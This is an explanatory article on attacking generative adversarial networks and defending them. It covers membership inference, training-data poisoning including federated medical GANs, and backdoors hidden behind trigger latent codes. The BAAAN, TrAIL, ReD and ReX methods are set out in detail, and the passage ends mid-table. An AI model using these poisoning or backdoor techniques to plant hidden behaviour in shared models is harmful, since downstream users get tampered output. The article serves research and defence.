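# Attacks on generative adversarial networks and the defences against them

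## What is a GAN, and where can it be attacked?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other until one produces realistic data, such as a photograph of a person who does not exist, a second of speech or a row in a table of patients. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which set the standard for synthetic images for several years. Newer diffusion models have since replaced it for much of that work, but GANs remain common in audio and synthetic health data, and many of the fastest image generators get their speed from GAN-style training.

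The network that produces the data is the generator. In the basic design its input is a latent code, a vector of random numbers, and each code yields one synthetic item. The other network, the discriminator, receives an item that is either real or synthetic and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the item is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side forcing the other to improve. In mathematical form the contest is

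$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a data item and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real data. The latent code $z$ is drawn from the distribution $p_z$, usually a normal distribution. $G(z)$ is the item the generator makes from $z$, $D(x)$ is the discriminator's score for $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many draws. The quantity $V$ rises when the discriminator gives real items scores near 1 and synthetic items scores near 0, so training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it.

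In practice, the program alternates between updating the discriminator on a small batch of real and synthetic items and updating the generator. Early in training, the synthetic items are so poor that changes to the generator hardly affect the second term, so the generator gets almost no signal to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same fixed point but gives a much stronger signal at the start. They also warned that a generator trained too far ahead of its discriminator can map many latent codes to the same output, a failure now known as mode collapse.

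### The ideal discriminator

Suppose the generator stays fixed and the discriminator may take any value at any point, with no limit on its capacity. What should $D(x)$ be? Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) sets this as an exercise, and the answer takes a few lines. Write $p_{\text{gen}}$ for the distribution of the generator's output. Then $V$ is a sum over all points $x$ (strictly, an integral), and each point contributes

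$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1 - D(x))$$

Because $D(x)$ is free at every point, one can maximise each contribution separately. For positive constants $a$ and $b$, the function $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ has slope $a/y - b/(1-y)$, which is zero at $y = a/(a+b)$, and the function peaks there. So the ideal discriminator is

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

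At a point where the real data have density 0.3 and the generator's output has density 0.1, the ideal score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. If the discriminator receives real and synthetic items in equal numbers, three out of four items at that point are real, so 0.75 is the correct probability that an item there is real. When the generator matches the real distribution exactly, the two densities are equal everywhere and the ideal score is 1/2 for every item.

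That derivation assumes the true distribution of real data, which nobody has. A developer has a finite list of records, whose distribution is a set of spikes, one at each record, with nothing in between. With this distribution in the formula, the ratio is 1 at a training record, because a generator with continuous output puts practically no probability on any exact point. At an equally genuine record that the developer happened to leave out, there is no spike, so the ratio is 0. A discriminator that reached this state would separate training records from everything else, rather than real records from synthetic ones.

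Real discriminators stop well short of this. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated the updates partly because fully optimising the discriminator on finite data would overfit it. But an attacker can use even a partial version of the same gap. If training records score higher on average than other genuine records, the score helps with membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. A discriminator that has memorised its data can also pass some of it on to the generator, which in the basic design never receives training records and learns about the data only through the discriminator's responses.

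### Inputs other than noise

The GAN described so far starts from noise alone, so its user cannot choose what kind of item it produces. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive extra information, such as a class label (Cai, Xiong and colleagues, 2020, *Generative Adversarial Networks*). The discriminator judges the item and the label together, so the generator has to produce a convincing item of that class.

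The main input to an image-to-image GAN is a picture. The generator might turn a sketch into a photograph, or a blurred photograph into a sharp one. Some of these models use no random numbers. The picture input matters for security because users of an image-to-image service supply it, so an attacker can too. The operator of a noise-driven GAN, by contrast, can draw the latent code on its own server and show the user only the result.

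Like a GAN, a diffusion model learns to generate realistic data. During training, a program adds noise to real data in small steps until nothing recognisable is left, and a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The basic method needs no discriminator, but it takes many passes through the network to make one image. A GAN needs only one pass, and this speed is a large part of why GANs are still used.

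### FID and AUC

Two measures recur throughout the research on attacks and defences. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Researchers run both sets through Inception, an image classifier, and take the values from one of its last layers, which summarise what each picture contains. They then compute the mean and the covariance of those values for each set:

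$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The $\mu$ terms are the means, the $\Sigma$ terms are the covariance matrices, $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and identical statistics give zero. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports an improvement in FID from 3.43 to 2.18 for single-step generation at 256 by 256 pixels on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. FID does not measure privacy, because a generator that reproduced its training set would score almost perfectly.

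AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a test separates positive cases from negative ones, such as training records from other records. It is the chance that the test scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three training records score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two other records score 0.5 and 0.3, the training record scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because AUC averages over all cases, a test with an AUC near 0.5 may still identify a few people with near certainty.

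### What an attacker can reach

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An attack's success rate means little without one, because an attack that needs the full set of weights is no danger to a company that releases only images.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) sorts attackers' aims into two groups, breaking the model so that it produces bad output and stealing confidential information. It divides a GAN into five components: the training data, the latent code, the generator, the discriminator and the generated data. To an attacker, the generator and the discriminator are both files of weights, which the owner may keep private, publish in full or publish in part. The discriminator is not needed after training, so an owner has little reason to release it, though Sun and colleagues note that some may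 do so as a testing tool.

Image-to-image GANs call for one addition, the input picture. Sun and colleagues discussed altered pictures only for variational autoencoders, a different kind of generative model in which one network compresses an image and another rebuilds it. With that addition, and with the two networks under one heading, the points of contact are these:

| What the attacker touches | What the attacker does | What the attacker may gain |
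|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds or alters records before training (poisoning) | Worse output, or output of the attacker's choosing, sometimes only for special inputs called triggers (a backdoor) |
| Weights | Reads them, or alters them and passes the model on | Better evidence about the training data, or a backdoor in other people's copies |
| Latent code | Searches for a code that a sound generator maps to a bad result | Output that the owner never intended |
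| Input image | Makes small changes to the picture before the GAN processes it | A spoiled or redirected result |
| Outputs | Collects generated samples, or edits them | Clues to who was in the training data, a copy of the model (model extraction), or images that nobody can trace to their source |

An attacker's level of access is separate from the point of contact. An attacker with white-box access can see the weights, and so can calculate exactly how a small change to the latent code would change the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs. Sun and colleagues defined an intermediate "partial black-box" attacker, who lacks the weights but has more than the outputs. A user of a web service that lets its users choose the latent code would have this level of access.

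They also described an "internal" attacker, who has the training data and the training algorithm. For poisoning, the term is too narrow because it suggests an employee. If a developer gathers pictures from the open web, anyone who posts a picture there can change the training data without seeing the model's weights or outputs.

Attacks on classifiers have to be adapted for GANs. The standard versions of membership inference and model extraction use the confidence score that a classifier returns with its label, but a generator returns only data. Sun and colleagues pointed out that the discriminator is the exception, since it is itself a classifier. Unlike a classifier, a generator is built to produce samples that resemble its training data, so every sample reveals a little about that data even when the model works as intended.

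### Attacks made with GANs

A second body of research uses the same vocabulary, but in it the GAN is the attacker's tool and the target is some other system. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) surveys this work, with an emphasis on attacks against machine-learning systems. Three early cases illustrate it.

In *DeepMasterPrints* (2017), Bontrager, Roy and colleagues trained a GAN on real fingerprints, then searched its latent codes for synthetic prints that a fingerprint recogniser would match to many different people. *PassGAN* (2017) generated password guesses and matched some passwords that hand-written guessing rules had missed, but it needed more guesses than the rules to match the same number. In *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017), the attacker joins a group that trains a shared model without pooling its data, and uses a GAN during training to produce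 samples resembling another member's private records.

Attacks that use a GAN can share techniques with attacks on one. Bontrager and colleagues searched through latent codes much as someone would to make a generator malfunction, but their generator worked as they intended and the fingerprint recogniser failed. Defenders can use GANs too, as in Defense-GAN, which cleans a classifier's inputs. The attacks that follow from the table above harm the GAN, its owner or the people in its training data.

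### Where GANs are in use now

GANs are widely used in speech synthesis. Many systems first predict an acoustic description of the speech, which a network called a vocoder then turns into a waveform. *RAF* (2026) calls HiFi-GAN one of the most widely adopted vocoders and uses it as a baseline alongside BigVGAN and Vocos, which also train against discriminators. A system may use several discriminators at once. In BigVGAN, according to *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), one kind examines the repeating structure of the sound wave and another examines spectrograms (pictures of its frequencies over time) at several resolutions.

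In super-resolution, the task of enlarging an image while restoring its detail, GANs are now used alongside diffusion models. *The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks 16 entries to a contest for models that run on phones and enlarge 128-pixel images to 512 pixels. Single-step diffusion models dominated the submissions, but the second-placed team fine-tuned the weights of Real-ESRGAN, an established GAN, without a discriminator. Its model ran about 22 times as fast as the diffusion baseline, with modestly lower quality than the best diffusion entries. The third-placed team compressed a diffusion model using an adversarial loss, a training signal that comes from a discriminator.

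That combination is now common in image generators built for speed. Developers start with a slow diffusion model, the teacher, and train a student model to produce similar results in far fewer steps. One part of the loss pulls the student towards the teacher. The other comes from a discriminator that compares the student's images with real ones or with the teacher's, as *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) reports a reduction from more than 50 steps to between one and four.

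*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) lists two well-known releases, SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell, as products of this kind of training, although FLUX Schnell's developers have not disclosed the full recipe. The adversarial term can have a small weight, such as 0.13 in the four-step version of *Mage-Flow* (2026). For video, the developers of *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) added an adversarial round after finding that their first round of compression gave speed but poor visual fidelity. These models are hybrids, and an attack on a classic GAN may or may not work on them. Users receive only the student, so an attack that needs the discriminator's scores cannot get them unless the developer also releases the discriminator.

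The privacy risk is clearest with synthetic tables, because the training records often describe patients. Hospitals and researchers want data they can share or enlarge without exposing anyone, and a generator seems to offer that. Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, reviewed 37 clinical studies from 2019 to 2025 and found that GANs predominated. In one study, on diagnosing appendicitis, the researchers had data on 2,579 real patients and generated 9,736 synthetic ones.

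GANs no longer produce the highest-quality synthetic tables. *Context-Conditioned Generative Models Enable Subnational Refinement of Sparse Humanitarian Surveys* (2026) notes that higher fidelity has been reported for generators based on diffusion or language models than for CTGAN, the GAN that researchers most often use as a baseline for tables. People still use CTGAN, partly because a popular software library includes it.

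*Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* (2026) observes that data quality and privacy risk often rise together as a generator trains, so the choice of when to stop training affects the privacy of the people in the table. Castagno and colleagues noted that a synthetic table can still expose real people through, among other things, rare combinations of attributes, outlying patients and memorisation. Only 9 of their 37 studies used a formal privacy model.

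## Can tampering with the training data spoil or steer a GAN?

When an attacker changes a GAN's training data, training carries the change into the generator. To estimate how much of it arrives, treat the training set as a mixture. If a share $\alpha$ of the records is poison, the training distribution is

$$p_{\text{train}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{poison}}$$

A generator that fits this distribution perfectly reproduces both parts in proportion. If 1,000 of 10,000 training images are poisoned, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and about one in ten of its outputs resembles the poisoned images.

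The discriminator pushes the generator to reproduce poisoned images, because the objective treats them exactly like rare genuine ones. If the generator makes only clean images, its density at a poisoned image is zero. The ideal discriminator therefore gives that image a score of 1, and the generator can do better by starting to produce such images.

In a conditional GAN, the proportion of poisoned images applies separately to each label. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to a label that has 500 genuine ones, half the output under that label is poison, even when the poisoned images make up only 5% of the whole set.

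Real training departs from the estimate in both directions. A generator that drops modes may leave out a small cluster of poison, or it may overproduce it. Poison that disrupts the competition between the two networks can also ruin outputs that contain none of the attacker's content. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) trained twenty GANs on photographs of faces, about 45% of which had high cheekbones. According to an automatic classifier, the share in the generated faces ranged from 6% to 51%, with a median near 21%. The classifier makes mistakes, but GANs that matched the training data perfectly would have given about 45% every time.

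In a 2021 survey, Sun and colleagues found only two papers on poisoning deep generative models. In later work, the attacker aims to make the output useless, to put particular content into it, or to change how often two features occur together without changing how common each feature is.

### Spoiling a GAN that several hospitals train together

In federated learning, several hospitals can train one model without pooling their patients' images. Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, studied a version where each hospital trains its own generator and discriminator, keeps the discriminator, and sends the generator's weights to a central server. The server averages the generators and returns the result for another round of training. It never receives the hospitals' images, so it cannot check them for poison.

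The experiment simulated four hospitals, each with 1,000 photographs of skin lesions. One malicious hospital pasted the same square of random colours into the bottom right corner of all its images, covering 0.39% of each. It otherwise followed the rules.

The attack corrupted whole images and raised FID from 121.76 to 393.86, whereas by the mixture argument about a quarter of the outputs should have had a coloured square in the corner and an otherwise normal lesion. The malicious hospital's discriminator could tell real images from synthetic ones just by checking for the square, which marked the real ones, so its loss fell almost to zero at the start of training. It therefore gave the local generator no useful information about lesions. That generator got worse, and averaging spread the damage to everyone. Jin and Li called this a backdoor attack because they took the square from backdoor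 attacks on classifiers, but this attack doesn't require anyone to show the model a trigger later.

Their detection method, which they later named FedDetect, looks for signs of this damage. After ten warm-up rounds, the server collects each generator's loss and searches for outliers with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a set of numbers at random points. A number far from the rest ends up alone after a few splits. Each time the server flags a hospital, it adds one to that hospital's count $c$ and multiplies the hospital's weight in the average by $0.9^c$. Ten flags multiply the weight by $0.9^{1+2+\dots+10} = 0.9^{55}$, reducing it to about 0.3% of its starting value before the server rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

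Detection brought the FID back to 131.72. Jin and Li also tried a different training objective, WGAN-GP, in which the discriminator gives scores on an open-ended scale and is penalised if they change too steeply. The generator therefore still gets a usable signal when the discriminator can easily tell real data from synthetic. WGAN-GP alone gave an FID of 110.40, and combining it with detection gave 102.53.

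These last two figures are better than the one with no attack, but Jin and Li changed the optimiser and a normalisation step along with the objective. They reported no unattacked run with the new set-up, so some of the gain may come from a better GAN. With WGAN-GP alone, FID improved even though the poison still left a visible square in some images.

*Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (Jin and Li, 2022) repeated the test with larger squares and added chest X-rays. It measured the results with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look (lower is better). Without an attack, synthetic X-rays scored 0.37 for healthy chests and 0.42 for pneumonia. Under attack, the average score was 0.41 with FedDetect, 0.64 after retraining on clean images, 0.65 with flipped or rotated training images, and 0.79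 with an averaging rule designed to resist malicious participants.

FedDetect assumes that fewer than half the hospitals are malicious, and the server ignores any round in which it flags half or more. It also assumes that hospitals report their losses honestly, which Jin and Li would ensure with trusted hardware. The simulated hospitals held random, equal portions of one dataset, so honest losses resembled each other. Real hospitals have different scanners and patients, and an honest hospital with unusual cases might stand out just as a malicious one does. An attacker could also choose poison that gives the discriminator no shortcut, which should leave the loss looking ordinary, but Jin and Li did not test this.

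### Inserting chosen content

The mixture argument implies that an attacker who wants a GAN to produce particular content at all times needs enough copies of it in the training set. An attacker may prefer content that appears only in response to a trigger, but according to Mohus and colleagues, existing backdoor attacks on generative models need some control over training as well as the data.

In *VagueGAN*, Faisal and Jhuma (2025) claimed to insert hidden behaviour while keeping the output attractive. Their system has three networks that train together. The attacker's network, PoisonerNet, adds a faint pattern to a picture, changing each pixel by at most 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. The other two networks are the victim, an ordinary generator and discriminator except that the generator takes a picture as well as random numbers. PoisonerNet alters the picture in about 30% of training steps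 and uses the discriminator's responses to improve its pattern, so this attacker has to take part in the training.

The evidence is weak. The reported results come from a single training image, although the set-up description also names two standard datasets. To test whether a defender could find the poison, Faisal and Jhuma flagged the 10% of samples that the discriminator scored as most unusual. Of the flagged samples, 30.0% were poisoned, and the test caught 10.5% of all the poison. Flagging samples at random would have given about 30% and 10%. The detector therefore did about as well as chance, but this would also have happened if the pattern had no effect.

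To look for a backdoor, Faisal and Jhuma put a small square on the input picture and measured how much the same spot changed in the output, which was 0.0236. A clean generator's output might change just as much, since it is also built from the input picture, but they gave no figure for a clean generator. The square was also not the pattern PoisonerNet had learned to add.

They then passed outlines of the pictures to Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, and concluded that the poison survived. But they drew the outlines of clean and poisoned pictures with different edge-detection methods, and that difference alone could change the final image. They also did not retrain Stable Diffusion, so the test did not measure the effect of poisoning a diffusion model's training data.

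### Changing which features go together

Associative poisoning, a method from Mohus and colleagues, changes the relation between two features. The attacker knows the training data but not the model or the training procedure. To make the features occur together more often, the attacker replaces some records that have only the first feature with records that have both, and an equal number that have only the second with records that have neither. These changes add the second feature to as many records as they remove it from, so each feature stays as common as before.

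In their largest attack on the face photographs, they linked high cheekbones with being male. They replaced 70,170 of 121,599 training images, or 58%. The rounded shares are as follows, with the last column calculated from the size of the change:

| Features in the photograph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26% | 55% |
| Male only | 29% | 0% |
| High cheekbones only | 32% | 3% |
| Both | 13% | 42% |

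High cheekbones still appear in 45% of the photographs and men in 42%. To measure the link, Mohus and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for independent features:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{P_{11}P_{00} - P_{10}P_{01}}{\sqrt{u(1-u)\,v(1-v)}}$$

Here $P_{11}$ is the share of records with both features, $P_{00}$ the share with neither, $P_{10}$ and $P_{01}$ the shares with only one, and $u$ and $v$ the overall rates of the two features. If the attack adds $s$ to $P_{11}$ and $P_{00}$ and subtracts $s$ from the other two, the numerator grows by $s$ and the denominator stays the same. With the shares above, the correlation in the training data rises from about −0.24 to 0.94.

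They also measured mutual information, $\sum P_{ij}\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$, where $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the rates at which the two features' values occur separately. It is zero when the features are independent and grows with dependence in either direction.

Mohus and colleagues tested Diffusion StyleGAN, a GAN that adds noise to the images its discriminator sees, and DDPM-IP, a diffusion model. They used faces and photographs of food at 64 by 64 pixels. For each setting they trained ten clean and ten poisoned generators, then used classifiers to find the features in the output. The figures below are averages for the clean and then the poisoned generators, and "significant" means a two-sided $p$ below 0.05:

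| Feature pair | Model | Mutual information | Correlation | FID after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | GAN | 0.008 → 0.119 | 0.131 → 0.483 | Significantly worse |
| High cheekbones, male | GAN | 0.009 → 0.093 | −0.135 → 0.440 | Significantly worse |
| Vanilla, baking soda | GAN | 0.000 → 0.031 | 0.000 → 0.275 | Significantly better |
| Olive oil, eggs | GAN | 0.010 → 0.007 | −0.143 → −0.117 | No significant change |
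| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion | 0.000 → 0.022 | 0.018 → 0.201 | No significant change |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion | 0.002 → 0.012 | −0.063 → 0.161 | No significant change |

The correlation rose in all six cases. Mutual information fell for olive oil and eggs because the two were negatively correlated at first and the attack moved them towards independence. The GAN's output changed much less than the training data. The correlation between cheekbones and men reached 0.44 in the output, against 0.94 in the photographs. Mohus and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect fitting and classifier errors.

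The paper describes the FID scores as nearly identical, but its own tests found a significant difference for three of the four GAN pairs. A developer would still struggle to use this difference to detect poisoning, because the score moved in both directions, developers normally have no clean version of the model for comparison, and they would compute FID against the poisoned training set. The rates of the individual features showed no significant change, but when a rate varies from 6% to 51% between training runs, ten models per group could easily be too few to reveal a sizeable shift.

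Few attackers could replace 58% of a dataset. In a separate test on open mouths and lipstick, the effect on the GAN was clear when the attacker controlled 10% of the data, but not 5%. The method also worked poorly when it targeted average colours. Only one of six colour attacks significantly changed the GAN's output, and an attempt to strengthen the link between green and blue in the diffusion model weakened it instead.

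The largest attack may also have been easy to detect. It used 70,170 replacements, all drawn from a held-out fifth of the data that contains only about 40,500 face photographs. Some photographs must therefore have appeared more than once, and a check for duplicates would find them. An attacker with a larger supply of photographs could avoid these duplicates.

### What the defences assume

*Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023) reviews 86 papers and finds few defences in use other than differential privacy. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single record, but poisoners usually control many. Mohus and Li also judged two defences for classifiers unsuitable for generative models: removing suspicious neurons and clustering the model's output activations.

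Filters that look for unusual records depend on poison being rare and each poisoned record standing out. Anyone who could see the images would easily find the coloured square. Associative poisoning can use genuine photographs, so no single record looks wrong. Another defence for classifiers drops any training sample that lowers accuracy. A GAN has no comparable accuracy score, and repeated retraining would be slow, since each model in the associative poisoning experiments took four to eight days to train on one GPU.

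Mohus and colleagues proposed a defence but did not test it. Under it, the developer measures the link between every pair of labelled features, flags the most extreme pairs, and resamples or relabels the data until those features are independent. The researchers pointed out that many datasets lack the necessary labels, that resampling can discard a lot of data, and that some legitimate links are stronger than malicious ones. The number of pairs to check also grows quickly with the number of features, reaching 780 for 40 features.

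The developer of a conditional GAN can counter wrong labels by adding the same errors to the synthetic data during training. If 20% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong, the developer also flips 20% of the labels on synthetic images before the discriminator sees them. The generator can then match the mislabelled data only by producing images that fit their original labels. With a flip rate $r$, a class that makes up a share $q$ of the clean data has a recorded share of $(1-r)q + r(1-q) = r + (1-2r)q$. The developer can recover $q$ from this unless $r$ is one half, when the labels carry no information. The method assumes that the developer knows or can estimate $r$, and that errors are random within each class. An attacker can violate the second assumption by choosing which images to mislabel, or avoid the defence by leaving every label correct.

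Other defences change the objective so that outliers count for less. WGAN-GP estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the share of data moved times the distance it moves. If 1% of the records lie 100 units from everything else, omitting them adds about 0.01 × 100 = 1 to a generator's Wasserstein distance, as much as misplacing all its output by one unit. A few extreme records therefore have great influence. Robust optimal transport ignores or gives less weight to a limited share of the data, choosing the records that add most to the distance. With a limit of 10%, it can drop 1,000 distant poisoned images out of 10,000. If the poisoned images lie close to ordinary ones, dropping them reduces the distance only a little, and the method may discard rare genuine images instead.

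Research has proved firmer guarantees for GANs used as robust estimators on simpler problems. Suppose the clean data follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and an attacker can set a share $\alpha$ of the values to anything. If 90% of the values centre on 0 and 10% sit at 100, the ordinary average is 10. A GAN whose generator can produce only normal distributions of a fixed width cannot fit the main cluster and also reproduce the distant one. With a suitably limited discriminator, the error in its estimated mean is bounded by an amount that depends on $\alpha$ but not on how far away the attacker puts the poison. The guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be well below one half and the clean data to have a known shape. An image generator is not restricted to distributions of a known shape, so it can learn the poison along with the clean data.

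Poison that resembles ordinary data defeats all these methods for the same reason. After associative poisoning with new, genuine photographs, the dataset could be an untampered sample from a population in which high cheekbones are more common among men, and no calculation on the dataset alone can show whether it was poisoned.

A separate, trusted sample could expose the shifts in the GAN's faces if someone thinks to check that pair. With 400 labelled photographs, an estimate of the correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to reveal them. Mohus and colleagues recommended a small trusted dataset or an expert review for this purpose, although they called it unrealistic to expect a dataset guaranteed to be clean.

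## Can a generator carry a hidden backdoor?

An attacker who trains the generator, or alters a finished one, has much finer control over its behaviour than one who only poisons the training data, and can give it a backdoor that stays hidden until a trigger arrives. An ordinary GAN takes no input picture, so the trigger is a particular latent code.

The victim is a person or company that downloads a trained generator, usually because training one is expensive. StyleGAN, a GAN that produces photographs of faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, reportedly took more than 41 days to train on one data-centre GPU. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) considered an attacker who trains such a model, or tampers with somebody else's, and uploads it to a public collection.

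The harm depends on how much the attacker controls the latent codes once the generator is in use. An insider might feed in the trigger directly. An outsider might know the seed, the number that determines a random-number generator's output. Developers often release a model with sample code that sets the seed, as StyleGAN's did. An attacker could calculate, say, the fifth latent code a user will draw with that seed, make it the trigger, and wait for someone to run the sample code unchanged.

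An attacker without such control can expect that the trigger will almost never come up. Rawat and colleagues argued that the possibility alone still does damage. A compliance officer who learned that a generator could produce illegal images would shut it down, and the company might have to scrap any other model trained on its output. This harm is plausible, but it arises only if someone finds the backdoor or the attacker announces it.

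### Two aims in one loss

The attacker wants fidelity, meaning that the trigger produces the target output, and stealth, meaning that ordinary latent codes still produce ordinary output. Rawat and colleagues put both into one training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much fidelity counts against stealth. With one trigger $z_{\text{trigger}}$ and one target image $x_{\text{target}}$, the fidelity term is the squared distance between the target and what the backdoored generator $G^*$ makes of the trigger:

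$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} = \lVert G^*(z_{\text{trigger}}) - x_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

The balance needed little tuning. On small image generators, the attack was effective for any $\lambda$ between 1 and 100, probably because networks with more than 2.3 million parameters have spare capacity.

Their Proposition 1 sets two conditions for meeting both aims perfectly. There must be at least as many triggers as target outputs, because a generator returns only one output for each code. If the target outputs never occur in the real data, the triggers must also have zero probability under ordinary sampling. The second condition is easy to meet, since any single point has zero probability under a normal distribution.

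A backdoor can have infinitely many triggers and still stay hidden during ordinary sampling. In one experiment, each latent code had 100 numbers, and the triggers were all the codes whose first 50 numbers were exactly zero. Ordinary sampling never produces such a code, but the other 50 numbers can vary freely, so the attacker can use them as the input to a hidden second generator.

### How an attacker builds the backdoor

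Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, described the first backdoor attack on GANs. Their attacker controls training and uses two discriminators. One compares the output for ordinary codes $z$ with the real data. The other compares the output for triggered codes $z_{\text{bd}}$ with the data that the attacker wants to hide. The generator tries to maximise its average success against both:

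$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D_{\text{bd}}(G(z_{\text{bd}}))]$$

To make a triggered code, the attacker draws an ordinary code and sets its last number to −100. The other numbers still vary, so different triggered codes can give different images. The chance that a standard normal draw falls at −100 or below is about $10^{-2174}$, so the trigger never appears unless the attacker supplies it.

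Salem and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and CelebA (celebrity faces). The hidden output was a subset of the normal output, such as the digits 0 to 4 or only women's faces. Such a backdoor could skew a synthetic dataset without producing any odd-looking images. On ordinary codes, the backdoored GAN's FID was 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's on MNIST, 1.25% better on CIFAR-10 and about 2% better on CelebA.

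Salem and colleagues also hid handwritten digits in a CIFAR-10 generator. Its FID on ordinary codes was 8.7, which they reported as 1.6% worse than a clean GAN's. In the earlier test, they reported the same score as 1.25% better. The clean baselines must have differed by a few per cent, so changes this small probably reflect chance variation in training. The hidden digits had an FID of 4.6, about 3.4% worse than those of a GAN trained openly on digits. They tested no defences.

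BAAAN requires the training data and a full training run with an extra discriminator, so an attacker who starts from a trained model as large as StyleGAN can't use it. Rawat and colleagues compared BAAAN with two simple attacks and three of their own.

The simplest attack is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds copies of the target to the training set. This requires access to the training data and control of the GAN's training. The target then also appears in ordinary output, as expected from the mixture argument. Reasonable fidelity required at least 10% poison, at which point the attack was no longer stealthy and training became unstable.

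A computation bypass needs only a finished generator $G$. The attacker trains a second generator for the target output and adds a switch:

$$G^*(z) = \begin{cases} G_{\text{target}}(z) & \text{if } z \text{ is a trigger} \\ G(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Fidelity depends only on the second generator and stealth is perfect, but anyone who inspects the network's structure will see two parallel paths and a branch that no normal generator has.

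TrAIL (training with adversarial loss) avoids the odd structure because the attacker trains a standard network from scratch. The normal generator loss serves as the stealth term, and the attacker adds the fidelity term to it. The attacker needs the training data and the skill to train a GAN. Unlike BAAAN, TrAIL also works for variational autoencoders.

With ReD (retraining with distillation), the attacker starts from a copy of a finished generator and needs no data. The stealth term is the average squared distance between the new generator's output and the original's:

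$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\lVert G^*(z) - G(z) \rVert^2$$

The original generator gives the correct output for every ordinary input code, so the attacker can produce as many examples as the retraining requires. The retraining doesn't change the network's size or shape.

ReX (retraining with expansion) also needs only the finished generator. The attacker leaves all the old weights alone and adds new units beside the old ones in several consecutive layers. In the middle of the expanded part, a layer's weights have the form

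$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W^* \end{pmatrix}$$

where $W$ holds the old weights and $W^*$ the new ones. The zeros keep the old and new signals apart until the last expanded layer, which adds them together. Training changes only the new weights. They learn to contribute almost nothing for ordinary codes and, for the trigger, the difference between the normal output and the target.

Those zeros are also ReX's weakness. If the attacker doubles the inputs and outputs of a layer that has 100 of each, its matrix grows from 10,000 weights to 40,000. Two square blocks, containing 20,000 weights in total, are exactly zero.

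### What happened on small images

Rawat and colleagues tested the attacks on DCGAN, a standard early design for image GANs, with MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target was an icon of a devil's face, which looks nothing like the images in either dataset. They drew five triggers at random and set $\lambda$ to 1. The third column below gives the squared distance between the target and the output for the trigger. The second-to-last column shows how close a defender came to the target by drawing a million ordinary samples, and the last shows how close a defender came by optimising the code to match it.

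| Data | Generator | Distance at the trigger | FID | Closest of a million samples | Closest found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean | n/a | 7.676 | 1820.4 | 820.64 |
| MNIST | BAAAN | 0.143 | 9.712 | 1824.3 | 0.0814 |
| MNIST | TrAIL | 0.156 | 7.878 | 882.0 | 0.0983 |
| MNIST | ReD | 0.008 | 7.040 | 1814.1 | 0.0021 |
| MNIST | ReX | 0.407 | 6.984 | 1814.1 | 815.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | n/a | 51.425 | 1078.2 | 263.19 |
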